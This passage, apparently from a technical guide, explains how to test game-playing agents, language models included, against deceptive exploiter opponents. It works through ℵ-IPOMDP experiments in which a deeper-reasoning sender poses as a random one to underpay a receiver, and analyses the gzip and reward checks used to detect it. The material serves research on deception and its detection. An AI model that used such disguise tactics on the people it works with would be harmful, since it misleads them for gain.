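| Honest | Has the exploiter's skill and private information but doesn't mislead the agent | That the agent loses to better information rather than to deception |
| Random | Chooses each legal action with equal probability | That the agent doesn't understand the rules |
| Equal | Is a copy of the agent, or has the same depth and training | That the seat or ordinary bad luck explains the loss |
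| Reciprocator | Cooperates with cooperators and stops when the agent defects | That the agent avoids exploitation only by refusing to cooperate |

The reciprocator matters only in mixed-motive games, where it can change how a score should be interpreted. Suppose an agent averages 1.3 a round against an extorter with χ = 3, which gets 1.9 as a result. If the agent also averages 1.3 with tit-for-tat, it is probably uncooperative in general. If it averages 2.9 with tit-for-tat instead, it can cooperate well and is withholding cooperation specifically from the extorter.

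Good results against a random opponent are little evidence that an agent can hold up against a stronger one. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had three leading language models play Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to get four in a row. Each model won all ten games against a random player but lost all ten against Monte Carlo tree search, a program that evaluates moves by simulating many random continuations. The players swapped turn order halfway through, so moving first or second doesn't explain the result.

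With ten games per pairing, a model that lost every time could still have had a true win rate of up to about 28%. The tree-search program had no model of its opponents, so these losses show that it played Connect Four better, not that it had found a weakness peculiar to one of the models. Testers can easily adjust its strength by changing the number of simulations per move, which was 5,000 in Connect Four and 1,000 in two simpler games. This lets them build a series of opponents that search more but don't mentalise more deeply.

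### Matching compute and information

To attribute an agent's loss to one of its opponent's advantages, the tester has to keep the others equal. Deeper modelling usually takes more computation, so the tester should run a level-2 exploiter and a level-0 opponent against the same agent with equal computing budgets. The level-0 opponent can use the extra computation to look for longer patterns in the agent's past moves. If it wins just as much, depth was not the reason for the exploiter's success.

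De Weerd and colleagues found that in rock-paper-scissors, remembering more of the opponent's past behaviour seemed to help more than modelling its beliefs. In Limited Bidding, modelling beliefs gave an advantage that memory alone did not. A tester who used only rock-paper-scissors and didn't control for memory could easily attribute an advantage to belief modelling when it came from memory.

Learning speed also needs to be varied. In rock-paper-scissors matches between level-4 and level-3 players, the faster learner won, whichever level it played at. De Weerd and colleagues found this by testing both players' learning speeds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. Testing only one pair of speeds could have made deeper reasoning look like an advantage or a disadvantage.

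Besides the rules and the payoff table, an exploiter may have seen thousands of the agent's past games, or it may be able to query what the agent would do in any situation. The poker and Go exploiters had query access, which an opponent in ordinary play would not. Query access is appropriate for finding the worst case, but it can overstate the danger from an opponent that has to learn during the match. The tester can measure the difference by training a second exploiter that sees only what a real opponent would see.

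A simple design varies two advantages at a time. For example, the tester can build four opponents: shallow with little search, shallow with a lot, deep with little and deep with a lot. All four should have the same information and play the same number of rounds in each seat. If the agent loses 0.1 a round to the first opponent, 0.3 to the second, 0.15 to the third and 0.35 to the fourth, extra search adds 0.2 to the loss at either depth, and extra depth adds only 0.05 at either level of search. Testing the agent against only the fourth opponent would have shown the loss of 0.35 but not how little depth added to it.

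## A worked mixed-motive test: the repeated ultimatum game

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of a 2024 preprint, extends Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's IPOMDP framework. It simulates a repeated ultimatum game in which the sender of the offers reasons more deeply than the receiver and uses this to pay less. Giving the receiver a defence made the division more equal but often left the receiver with less, which makes the experiment a good exercise in interpreting mixed-motive results.

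### The game and the simple senders

A match has 12 rounds. In each round, the sender has 1 unit to divide and offers the receiver a share between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts an offer of 0.2, the receiver gets 0.2 and the sender keeps 0.8, but if the receiver rejects it, both get nothing for that round.

This game is mixed-motive only because the receiver can reject offers. Without rejection, the two payoffs would add up to 1 in every round, and subtracting one half from each would make the game zero-sum. Rejection adds an outcome that is worse for both players than an even split. It also lowers the sender's security level from 1 to 0, because the receiver can reject every offer. The receiver's security level is 0 with or without rejection, so any positive reward exceeds it, and the tester needs a more demanding baseline.

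The receiver is at level 0, which in this paper's numbering means it can model senders that don't model anyone. Its model includes three types of these senders. One chooses uniformly at random from the 11 possible offers. The other two are "threshold" senders, which value only what they keep above a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5. A sender with threshold ψ gets a payoff of 1 − a − ψ when an offer of a is accepted, so a sender with a threshold of 0.5 gains nothing from an even split.

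These thresholds affect what counts as fair. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes a(1 − a − ψ), so it sets the receiver's share at a = (1 − ψ)/2. The receiver therefore gets 0.45 a round from the low-threshold sender but only 0.25 from the high-threshold one. A tester who compared only the raw shares would mistake the high-threshold sender's Nash proposal for greed.

A threshold sender starts with a low offer. After a rejection it offers more than it just did, until it reaches its threshold, and after an acceptance it never offers more than the accepted amount. The receiver can exploit this by rejecting low offers until they stop rising. Alon and colleagues note that this already counts as deception under their definition, since the refusals mislead the sender about what the receiver would accept. Against a random sender, rejecting offers gains nothing because it doesn't affect later ones,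 so the receiver does best by accepting every offer.

### How the deeper sender poses as a random one

The exploiter is a level-1 sender with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5. It can simulate how each offer will change the receiver's beliefs, and it plans over the whole match. It opens with a relatively high offer, which a threshold sender would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply.

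A calculation with invented probabilities shows why the receiver falls for this. Suppose the receiver initially considers all three sender types equally likely, and a threshold sender would open with 0.5 only once in a thousand matches. A random sender does so with probability 1/11. After an opening offer of 0.5, the receiver uses Bayes' rule and becomes about 98% confident that the sender is random. If a threshold sender would offer 0.1 in round 2 60% of the time, seeing that offer lowers the receiver's confidence to about 87%. But if the receiver accepts 0.1 and the sender then offers 0.2, the receiver becomes certain that the sender is random, because a threshold sender never offers more than the receiver has just accepted.

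No later offer can change the receiver's belief, because the random type makes every offer with the same probability and both alternatives now have probability zero. The receiver has applied Bayes' rule correctly at each step, but its hypotheses never included the true explanation, a level-1 sender.

The false belief lowers the receiver's payoff because it stops the receiver from bargaining. A receiver that thinks the offers are random accepts 0.1 and leaves the next offer to chance, whereas it would reject 0.1 and hold out for more if it thought it was facing a threshold sender.

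Alon and colleagues argue that a deceiver can imitate any type that the receiver treats more favourably than the deceiver's real type, not just a random sender. Removing the random sender from the receiver's list would therefore stop that disguise but not necessarily others.

### Scoring the harm

The ideal measure would compare the receiver's reward with what it would have earned if it had seen through the bluff. The receiver can't calculate this because it lacks the deeper reasoning required. The paper instead subtracts the reward the receiver expected, given its beliefs, from the reward it got. A receiver that believes the offers are random and accepts all of them expects 0.5 a round, so if it gets 0.2, the score for that round is −0.3.

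On average, the low-threshold deceiver kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and the high-threshold deceiver kept 70% more. If the receiver expected the sender to keep 0.5 a round, the deceivers would have kept 0.7 and 0.85, leaving the receiver 0.3 and 0.15. The receiver didn't detect the deception or change its behaviour in either case.

This score depends on what the receiver expected as well as on what it lost. If a deeper receiver could have held out for 0.4, the deception reduced the shallow receiver's payoff by 0.2 a round, not 0.3. A pessimistic receiver that expected only 0.2 would score zero with the same payoff. The score can track one agent through a match, but it can't rank agents with different expectations. A tester who controls the simulation can estimate the real loss by having a level-2 receiver play the same sender.

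### Two checks on the sender's behaviour

The defence lets the receiver conclude that something is wrong without working out what. After each round, the receiver runs two checks on every type of sender it knows about.

The receiver first checks whether the offers look typical of that type. It simulates 200 sequences of offers that such a sender might have made and compresses each one with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. The receiver then compresses the real sequence and compares its size with the simulated ones. A parameter δ (delta) sets the acceptable range, so with δ = 0.1 the real sequence must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles. A sender that offers 0.1 over and over fails because its offers are too repetitive to pass as random.

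The paper also describes a simpler check, counting how often each offer appears, which suits senders whose offers don't depend on earlier rounds. In this game the receiver needs a method that uses the whole sequence, because a threshold sender's offers depend on what happened earlier.

For the second check, the receiver simulates the total reward it would have collected from that type by this point. Its actual total must fall between two percentiles of the simulated totals, set by ω (omega). At ω = 0.1 the band covers the middle 80% of the simulated totals, and at ω = 0.3 it covers the middle 40%.

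Suppose the receiver accepts every offer. After three rounds with a random sender, its total would be below 0.8 only about 9% of the time, so at ω = 0.1 the band starts at 0.8. A deceiver that has offered 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 has given only 0.7, so it fails the check in round 3. By the end of the match, the band starts at about 4.6 (0.38 a round) at ω = 0.1 and about 5.4 (0.45 a round) at ω = 0.3. The sender therefore has to give the receiver a minimum amount to keep up the disguise, whatever its intentions are.

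A type stays on the receiver's list only if it passes both checks. The receiver never restores a type it has crossed off, because the model assumes that senders don't change type during a match. When the list is empty, the receiver concludes that it can't model its opponent and switches to its *fallback policy*.

In the paper's algorithm, raising either δ or ω makes the defence stricter, but one passage describes a small ω as the strict setting. In the simpler check that counts offers, raising δ makes the defence more lenient. A tester can avoid confusion by reporting the band itself, such as "the middle 40%", along with the parameter.

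### The price of permanent rejection

The fallback policy in this game is to reject every remaining offer, however good. Game theorists call such a rule a *grim trigger*. (In a zero-sum game, the same defence falls back on the strategy that guarantees the security level.)

Suppose the receiver stops trusting its models with 8 rounds left, and the sender would otherwise keep offering 0.2. If the receiver rejects every remaining offer, it loses 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 and the sender loses 8 × 0.8 = 6.4. The sender loses four times as much, so the prospect of rejection gives it a strong reason to offer more. The threat weakens as the offers improve. At offers of 0.4, the receiver would lose 3.2 and the sender 4.8.

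The threat is also weaker against a sender with a high threshold. An accepted offer of 0.2 is worth only 0.3 to a sender with a threshold of 0.5, so the sender values its loss over the 8 rounds at 2.4. This is still more than the receiver loses, but only 1.5 times as much.

A threat of this kind needs to be made credible, because when the time comes to carry it out, the receiver would earn more by accepting the 0.2. The receiver's program forces it to reject, and Alon and colleagues let the sender know exactly how the program works, so the sender can foresee the punishment and change its offers to avoid it. An exploiter trained against an undefended receiver would not foresee the punishment and would trigger it, leaving both players with nothing for the rest of the match. A tester should run both kinds of exploiter, since only the informed one tests whether the threat deters.

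Deterrence also weakens towards the end of a match of known length. In round 12, a sender that offers 0.1 risks losing only 0.9, because it has already collected its share of the previous 11 rounds. Hiding the number of rounds would help for the same reason as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Results against three kinds of sender

Alon and colleagues tested 25 settings, combining five values of δ with five of ω, against a random sender and both deceivers. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The deceivers still posed as random senders, but they had to vary their offers rather than keep them all low. When δ was 0.3 instead, the low-threshold deceiver triggered the permanent rejection after six rounds, and the ratio was still lower than without the defence.

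The receiver's own reward varied much more. The paper compares it with a "sucker payoff" of 0.1 a round, which it uses as the benchmark for a receiver that the sender exploits.

| Sender | How the sender responds | Receiver's average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Doesn't respond | About 0.4 at lenient settings, compared with an expected 0.5, and little or nothing at strict ones |
| Deceiver with threshold 0.1 | Makes higher and more varied offers while this still pays | Above 0.1 at most settings, and about 0.2 at the best one |
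| Deceiver with threshold 0.5 | Soon sets off the permanent rejection, except at lenient settings | Below 0.1 unless δ and ω are both 0.1 |

The high-threshold deceiver in effect declines to engage, probably because keeping up its disguise would gain it little. At the minimum prices calculated above, doing so for the whole match would cost it about 0.38 a round at ω = 0.1, leaving it only 0.12 above its threshold. At ω = 0.3 it would be only 0.05 above. Alon and colleagues present its withdrawal as evidence of deterrence, and its reward does fall substantially. But the receiver earns less than the sucker payoff, so driving away the exploiter has not gained it a better partner.

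It is less clear whether the receiver gains from the defence against the low-threshold deceiver. Doubling its reward from 0.1 to 0.2 still leaves it worse off if it was getting about 0.3 without the defence, as the 40% figure suggests. The paper's text, unlike its table of settings, uses the game without the defence as the baseline. It reports that some settings didn't harm the receiver much, while others cut its reward by more than half. That sounds more like limiting the damage than making the receiver better off. The exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, because the earlier preprint by Alon and colleagues gave a much wider range for the deceivers, from almost nothing to almost 0.5 a round.

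The number of simulations is also uncertain, since the text gives 50 for each setting and the caption under the receiver's results gives 20. Either number is enough to distinguish a large effect, such as a fall from 0.5 to 0.4, from luck. With a random sender and no defence, luck typically moves the receiver's average by about 0.09 in a single match, but only by about 0.02 in an average of 20 matches and 0.013 in an average of 50. The number could matter to a tester picking the best of 25 similar settings, who should confirm the choice on new matches.

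The reward check triggered the rejection more often than the check on offers did, but which one came first depended on the sender. The check on offers was more likely to catch a low-threshold deceiver early, because that sender can make decent offers but tends to repeat them. The reward check was more likely to catch a high-threshold deceiver first, because that sender can't make decent offers. The journal version of the paper attributes the end of the matches at δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3 to the reward check, while the preprint attributes it to the check on offers. Recording every failed check, and repeating the test with each check switched off in turn, would show how much each contributes.

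### False alarms

A genuinely random sender can also fail these checks. At ω = 0.3, the reward band excludes the top 30% and the bottom 30% of honest totals, so even a single check at the end of the match would fail a random sender more than half the time. The receiver checks after every round and never forgives a failure, which makes failure even more likely.

When δ and ω were both 0.1, the chance of a false alarm stayed below one half, but it rose to almost 1 at the strictest settings. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism "overly aggressive" and leave a better balance to future work.

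Each of these errors greatly reduces the receiver's payoff. With 8 rounds left, a receiver that permanently rejects a random sender gives up an expected 8 × 0.5 = 4 units, compared with 1.6 for rejecting the deceiver that offers 0.2. The punishment also achieves nothing, because a random sender doesn't react to it.

The defence's value therefore depends on which senders the receiver expects to meet. Even at lenient settings, it lowered the receiver's payoff by about 0.1 a round with random senders. With low-threshold deceivers, it raised the payoff to at most about 0.1 above the sucker payoff. Even if a single setting could achieve both figures, the receiver would benefit overall only if deceivers outnumbered random senders.

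The receiver could easily improve the reward check by ignoring surpluses and reacting only to shortfalls. The check currently also fails a sender that is too generous, which accounts for about half of its false alarms in any one round. Alon and colleagues mention the option of ignoring surpluses but warn that unusual generosity may be preparation for a betrayal. The warning seems less important in this game, because a sender that turned stingy later would still have to keep the receiver's total above the lower limit.

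The receiver could also respond less drastically. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the pass-or-fail result with a degree of confidence, so that one odd offer doesn't end all cooperation, and note that if the players could communicate, a warning might be enough. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) detect deception by human players of the negotiation game Diplomacy, partly by calculating what a proposed deal is worth to each side. Most of the messages their method flagged were deceptive, whereas a language model used for comparison flagged many truthful ones. They propose using an alarm to give people a chance to question a suspicious offer, so a false alarm would do much less harm than if it led to permanent rejection.

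Giving the receiver more depth might not solve the problem either. *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) reports evidence that excessive mentalising leads to paranoid-like behaviour, in which an agent reads too much into what others do. A deeper receiver could see through this disguise and still raise false alarms.

### More equal but poorer

The preprint described the result of the defence as a "more equitable (if potentially less lucrative) outcome". The journal version keeps the claim about equity but drops the words in brackets, which matter more to a tester because a lower ratio can mean either that the sender pays more or that both players have stopped earning. The three invented matches below show the difference.

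| Match | Receiver | Sender | Ratio | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 12 offers of 0.2 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Accepts 12 offers of 0.3 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Accepts 4 offers of 0.3, then rejects everything | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The ratio falls by 42% in both the second and third matches. In the second, the receiver earns 50% more than in the first, because its threat works and it never has to carry it out. In the third, the receiver earns half as much as in the first. A tester who saw only the ratio couldn't tell the two matches apart, and one who used the payoff gap would rank the third match best.

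A full report should therefore give the ratio and both players' total rewards for each type of sender, alongside the undefended receiver's results. It should also give the share of rounds that ended in rejection and the round in which permanent rejection usually began, because these figures show whether the threat of rejection worked or the receiver had to carry it out. The same table should include the false-alarm rate and the receiver's shortfall from a fair baseline chosen in advance.

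The comparison should also include a receiver that doesn't model anyone, such as one that rejects every offer below 0.4. A deceiver that knows this rule does best by offering exactly 0.4, even with a threshold of 0.5, so the receiver gets 0.4 a round from either deceiver. It gets an average of about 0.45 from a random sender. These figures assume that players make no mistakes, which the simulated ones sometimes do, but they are well above the 0.2 and 0.4 that the more elaborate defence achieved. The rule fails against a sender with a threshold above 0.6, which would rather get nothing than offer 0.4. It also never gets more than 0.4 from an informed sender, even one that would offer more if it had to.

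## A worked zero-sum test: the game with a hidden payoff table

The appendix of the 2024 preprint by Alon and colleagues describes a second experiment, a zero-sum game in which one player may know something the other doesn't. The players also differ in depth of mentalising, so a raw score reflects both advantages. Calculating the value of the game separates them and changes how a tester should read the main result.

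### The rules and the two tables

The game uses one of two payoff tables, G1 or G2, chosen at random with equal probability, for all 12 rounds. In each round, the row player chooses top or bottom while the column player chooses left, middle or right. Each number in the tables is the row player's payoff, and the column player receives its negative.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G1, top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
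| **G1, bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **G2, top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **G2, bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player knows the table in half the matches, and the column player never does. Both players see the moves after every round but learn their payoffs only at the end. This delay keeps the table secret from the column player, but an informed row player can still work out its own payoff from the two moves.

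A column player who knew which table was in use would choose the column where they lose nothing, which is middle in G1 and left in G2. (The preprint's text reverses these two columns, but its printed tables show them as given here.) A column player who didn't know could lose 4 by choosing either one. The row player's choice affects the payoff only in the right column. Alon and colleagues adapted the game from an example in Zamir's *Repeated games of incomplete information* (1992).

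### The bluff, the counter-bluff and the fallback

The simplest informed row player, at level −1 in the preprint's numbering, assumes that the three columns are equally likely. In G1, top earns an average of 2 and bottom 2/3, so the player chooses top. In G2 it chooses bottom for the same reason. Its choice of row therefore unintentionally reveals to the column player which payoff table is in use.

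A level-0 column player knows this habit and infers the table from the row player's choices. It needs a few rounds to be confident, because the row player might be uninformed and choosing at random. If it sees top every time, it should be 75% sure of G1 after one round and 90% sure after three. It then plays middle, and both players get 0.

A level-1 row player predicts this inference and acts as if the other table applied. In G1 it plays bottom, so the column player concludes that the table is G2, plays left and loses 4. The row player wins 4 in the left column whichever row it plays, so it loses nothing by continuing to bluff. Alon and colleagues report an average difference of 7 between the two players' payoffs. In a zero-sum game, that means about +3.5 a round for the row player and −3.5 for the column player. Over the whole match, the row player earns about 6 points less than it would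 by winning the maximum of 4 every round. A single round in which the column player chose right against the bluff would account for this, since the row player would lose 2 instead of winning 4.

A level-2 column player expects the bluff. When it sees the row player choose bottom, it concludes that the table is G1 and plays right, so it earns 2 a round and the row player loses 2. The row player can only model a level-0 opponent, so it attributes the unexpected choices to random error and keeps bluffing.

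Alon and colleagues then give the row player the version of the ultimatum game's detection mechanism that counts how often each move appears. A column player who had fallen for the bluff would almost never play right, so a run of right moves triggers the mechanism. It does not check rewards because the payoffs are hidden, though an informed row player could have checked them, since it can calculate that it is losing 2 a round.

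After the alarm, the row player switches to its fallback policy, the *minimax row*, which is the row with the best worst case. In G1, the worst payoff is 0 for top and −2 for bottom, so it plays top. In G2, it plays bottom. The level −1 player chooses these same rows, so the bluffer's choice of row is no longer misleading. The column player, which has worked out the table by now, switches to the column where it loses nothing, and both players get 0.

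The defence clearly helps a row player that was losing 2 a round. Alon and colleagues count the result as a success because the difference between the players' payoffs shrinks, but the preprint doesn't compare those payoffs with the value of the game. The calculation that follows comes from analysing the game, not from the experiment, and assumes that the row player is informed.

### What the private information is worth

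The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the theory of such games in the 1960s. According to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015), the theory began with their reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The informed player can't use its information without giving some of it away. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, uses the same two tables as an example.

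Let p be the probability that the column player assigns to G1. Suppose first that the row player ignores what it knows. The players then in effect face the average of the two tables, weighted by p and 1 − p.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4p | 4 − 4p | 4p − 2 |
| **Bottom** | 4p | 4 − 4p | 2 − 4p |

In the right column, the better row pays |4p − 2|. The column player picks whichever column costs it least, so the value of this average game is

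u(p) = min(4p, 4 − 4p, |4p − 2|).

This value is zero at the starting point, p = 1/2, because the column player can play right and lose nothing on average. It is also zero at p = 0 and p = 1, where the column player knows the table. It peaks at 1 when p is 1/4 or 3/4. The row player therefore does best when the column player thinks one table is more likely but isn't sure.

The row player can bring this about by revealing the table only partly. Before the first round of a match in G1, it picks top with probability 3/4 and bottom with probability 1/4. In G2 it does the reverse. It then plays the row it picked in all 12 rounds. A column player who knows this strategy and sees top becomes 75% sure of G1, and later rounds tell it nothing more. Its three choices then have these average costs:

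- Left costs 4 × 3/4 = 3.
- Middle costs 4 × 1/4 = 1.
- Right costs 2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1.

The same losses apply after bottom, with left and middle swapped. An informed row player can therefore guarantee an average of 1 per round, even if the column player knows its strategy exactly.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem generalises this step. By this theorem, the long-run value of the repeated game is the height of the *concave envelope* of u at the starting probability (restated in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, 2025). The envelope is the lowest curve that stays on or above the graph of u and never bends upward, like a string stretched tightly over the graph. In this game, it rises to 1 at p = 1/4, stays flat until p = 3/4 and then falls, so the long-run value at p = 1/2 is 1.

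Renault's proof that the row player can't get more in the long run depends on how the column player's belief changes. A column player who applies Bayes' rule to a known strategy can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction, because it would already have moved the belief that way. The belief must also stay between 0 and 1, so its total movement is limited. After enough rounds, the row player reveals almost nothing new and earns at most u(p) at whatever belief p the column player has reached. The average of these payoffs can't exceed the envelope.

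### Holding the row player to 1

The row player can earn more per round in a short match than in a long one, because the column player has less time to use what it learns. In a single round, an informed row player that plays truthfully earns an average of 2 whichever column its opponent picks. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* gives the general limit. The extra total over N rounds is at most a constant times √N, so the extra average per round shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

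For these tables, a simple rule for the column player shows that the extra is exactly zero over 12 rounds. The column player divides the match into pairs of rounds and plays right in the first round of each pair. In the second, it plays middle if the row player played top in the first, and left if the row player played bottom.

| Table and row in the first round | First round | Second round | Total |
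|---|---|---|---|
| G1, top | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| G1, bottom | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| G2, top | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| G2, bottom | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The row player gets 2 from every pair of rounds, whatever it knows and whatever it does in the second round. The column player can follow this rule without any belief about the table or model of its opponent. The value of the 12-round game is exactly 1 per round, because the column player can hold the row player to that average and an informed row player can guarantee it.

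Simplified versions of the players show what goes wrong in the experiment. A "trusting" column player plays the right column in the first round and then assumes the row player's last move was truthful. A "suspicious" one assumes every row is a bluff and always plays the right column. The table gives the informed row player's average payoff per round over 12 rounds, with both payoff tables equally likely.

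| Row player | Trusting column player | Suspicious column player | Two-round rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always truthful | 0.17 | 2 | 1 |
| Always bluffs | 3.5 | −2 | 1 |
| Bluffs in a quarter of matches | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row of the table reproduces the two large payoffs in the experiment, +3.5 and −2. It also shows that the level-1 row player's mistake is to bluff every time. The safe strategy bluffs in only a quarter of matches, so a column player can't profit by assuming either that the row player is truthful or that it is bluffing.

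### Equal is not the same as unexploited

The game's value is 1, the payoff the row player would get under perfect play, so a tester can score the experiment by how far the row player's actual payoff is from 1.

| Match | Row player's average payoff | Compared with the value |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 row player against level-0 column player | About 3.5 | 2.5 above |
| Level-1 row player against level-2 column player | −2 | 3 below |
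| Row player after the fallback, against level-2 column player | 0 | 1 below |

Even a perfect column player would lose 1 a round because of the row player's information, so only losses above 1 show a failing in the column player. When the bluff works, the column player loses 3.5 a round, 2.5 of which comes from misreading the bluff. A tester who compared the result with zero would blame the column player for the whole 3.5.

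An informed row player could have secured 1 a round, so the defended row player still gives up 1 a round to its opponent at 0–0, even though the equal payoffs look fair. If both played perfectly, the row player would get +1 and the column player −1, a payoff gap of 2. A tester who aimed for the smallest gap would therefore prefer the 0–0 result to perfect play.

Exploitability gives the same ranking. If the row player always bluffs, its opponent can hold it to −2, so its exploitability is 3. If it plays the minimax row once its opponent knows the table, the opponent can hold it to 0, so its exploitability is 1 measured against the value of the whole game. If it bluffs in a quarter of matches, its exploitability is 0.

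The row player loses the missing point before the alarm goes off, by following a pattern that reveals the table to anyone who understands it. By the time of the alarm, the level-2 column player has worked out the table. The envelope is zero when p is 0 or 1, so the row player can't secure more than 0 a round from then on. The minimax row secures exactly that, so the fallback policy isn't really to blame. Detecting the exploiter stops further losses, but the column player still knows the table.

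Alon and colleagues use minimax for zero-sum games because it assumes the most harmful opponent, but reject it for mixed-motive games because it would keep the players from acting on their common interests. Even in a zero-sum game, the tester has to check which game the agent has solved. The minimax row solves a single round in which both players know the table. In the 12-round game with a hidden table, the solution is to bluff in a quarter of matches, which guarantees 1 instead of 0. An agent that fell back on the minimax row before revealing anything would be protecting itself against an opponent who knows the table, although its actual opponent doesn't.

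A false alarm can lower the row player's payoff here too. If a row player was successfully bluffing a level-0 column player, its payoff would drop from about 3.5 a round to 0 if it switched to the minimax row and the column player started to believe it. A row player that uses the safe strategy from the start doesn't need an alarm, but it earns only 1 a round from the trusting column player, about 2.5 less than it would by constantly bluffing.

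### Using the game as a test

The baseline of 1 applies to an informed row player. An uninformed row player can secure an average of only 0, because the column player can hold it to that by always playing right. The experiment includes both kinds of row player, so a tester should report their matches separately.

The column player isn't told whether the row player is informed. Suppose that informed row players always play truthfully, that uninformed ones pick a row at random and stick to it, and that both kinds are equally common. Seeing top again then makes the column player 75% sure of G1. By the same calculation as before, it loses at least 1 a round on average across the two kinds. It would therefore be wrong to fault a column player for losing more than 0 to uninformed opponents unless it knew that they were uninformed.

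Testing the safe row strategy also takes many matches, because one random choice decides the row for all 12 rounds. Against the suspicious column player, each match averages either +2 or −2 a round. The standard deviation of this per-round result is about 1.7 for one match and about 0.17 for the average of 100 matches. Adding more rounds to each match wouldn't reduce it. The tester can remove this variation by running matches in shuffled sets of eight, with four in G1 (three top, one bottom) and four in G2 (one top, three bottom).

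Subtracting 1 from each of the row player's payoffs and adding 1 to each of the column player's makes the value zero without changing either player's best strategy. A 0–0 result would then mean that neither player had done better than perfect play allows. The value also depends on the odds of the two tables. If chance picked G1 nine times out of ten, and the column player knew this, the long-run value given by the envelope would be 4 − 4 × 0.9 = 0.4.

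This game rewards partial disclosure, so an agent could pass by learning one bluffing rate. Renault gives two smaller, two-by-two games in which the informed row player should behave differently. In one, the row player loses 1 in a single cell, which is bottom right in the first table and top left in the second, and every other cell pays 0. The row player can always avoid the loss by playing top in the first table and bottom in the second, even though this reveals which table is in play.

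In the other game, the row player wins 1 in a single cell, top left in the first table and bottom right in the second. A truthful row player wins an average of 1/2 in the first round and nothing after that, because its opponent then knows which column to avoid. A player that chooses a row at random every round wins an average of 1/4 a round. Over 12 rounds, the truthful player wins 0.5 in total on average, and the random player wins 3.

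## Testing language-model agents

To let a language-model agent play a game, a program describes the rules and the play so far in a prompt, then turns the model's reply into a move. The baselines and exploiters described so far apply here too, but a language model can also do badly because of the prompt's wording, the order of the options or a misread number. A tester has to separate these causes from exploitation.

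### Setting up the test

The tester uses one fixed prompt and records it with the exact model version, the date, the reasoning effort and the *temperature*, which sets how random the choice of each word is. The prompt should state the goal, because otherwise a low score could reflect generosity. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told every model to maximise its own points. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, noticed that behaviour could change with the required answer format and settled on one. Running part of the test in a second format would show how much the format affects the results.

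Renaming the actions helps to disguise a famous game, but the new names and their order can affect play. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose between two words with equal probability, using eleven pairs of words. On average, the model chose one word of each pair 75.5% of the time when it came first and 62.6% when it came second. It also strongly preferred "sun" to "moon" in either order. This is another reason to vary the names and their order between matches.

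The model should play both roles. TERMS-Bench, a price-haggling test from *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), combines three bargaining situations with six types of scripted counterpart. In each combination, the model plays 50 episodes as the buyer and 50 as the seller, speaking first in half of each. Every model plays the same 1,800 episodes, with the same hidden prices and random draws.

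Running this many episodes is useful because the differences between models are often small. In the 1,200 episodes where a deal was possible, the margin of error on a model's share of the gains was about 0.014. With 100 episodes it would be about 0.05, and with 25 about 0.1, which is more than the gap between most of the leading models. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt every time, so the tester has to vary the game instead of just rerunning it.

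Each model should play a standard exploiter and the four control opponents (honest, random, equal and reciprocating). It should also play an exploiter trained against it, since the standard exploiter may miss the model's weaknesses.

The tester needs to separate rule errors from strategic losses. The tester can allow one retry after an unreadable reply, with an explanation of the error, and should count any remaining failures separately. TERMS-Bench reports a combined rate for prices outside the allowed range, invalid actions and breaches of the model's own price limit. The rate was zero for seven of the 13 models and reached 2.1% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Among these errors, a model that names a forbidden price has probably misread the rules, whereas one that gives up its price limit after a persuasive message may have lost to its opponent. Persuasion isn't the cause if the model breaches its limit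 just as often against a silent opponent.

The newest models in the studies below date from the first half of 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The results therefore don't describe today's strongest models, but the testing methods still apply.

### Knowing the right odds but not playing them

In matching pennies, an agent needs to be unpredictable, and the language models of 2025 were very bad at this. Yang and Zhang asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability 45% and "0" otherwise. In 100 separate calls, it answered "1" twice. All eight models tested behaved similarly, almost never giving an answer when its requested probability was just below one half and almost always giving it when the probability was just above. Raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum made little difference.

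A player who shows heads 49% of the time has an exploitability of only 0.02 a round, but a model that aims for 49% and shows tails nearly every time has an exploitability close to 1.

The models made the same mistake in a game where they had to work out the probabilities themselves. In an uneven version of matching pennies, the model tries to match its opponent's coin. The stake is $1.50 if the model picks heads and $1 if it picks tails. The safe strategy is to pick heads 40% of the time, which guarantees an average of zero. The payoffs give these exploitabilities:

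| How the model plays | Opponent's best reply | Exploitability per round |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 40% of the time | Either side | $0 |
| Heads 50% of the time | Tails | $0.25 |
| Always tails | Heads | $1 |
| Always heads | Tails | $1.50 |

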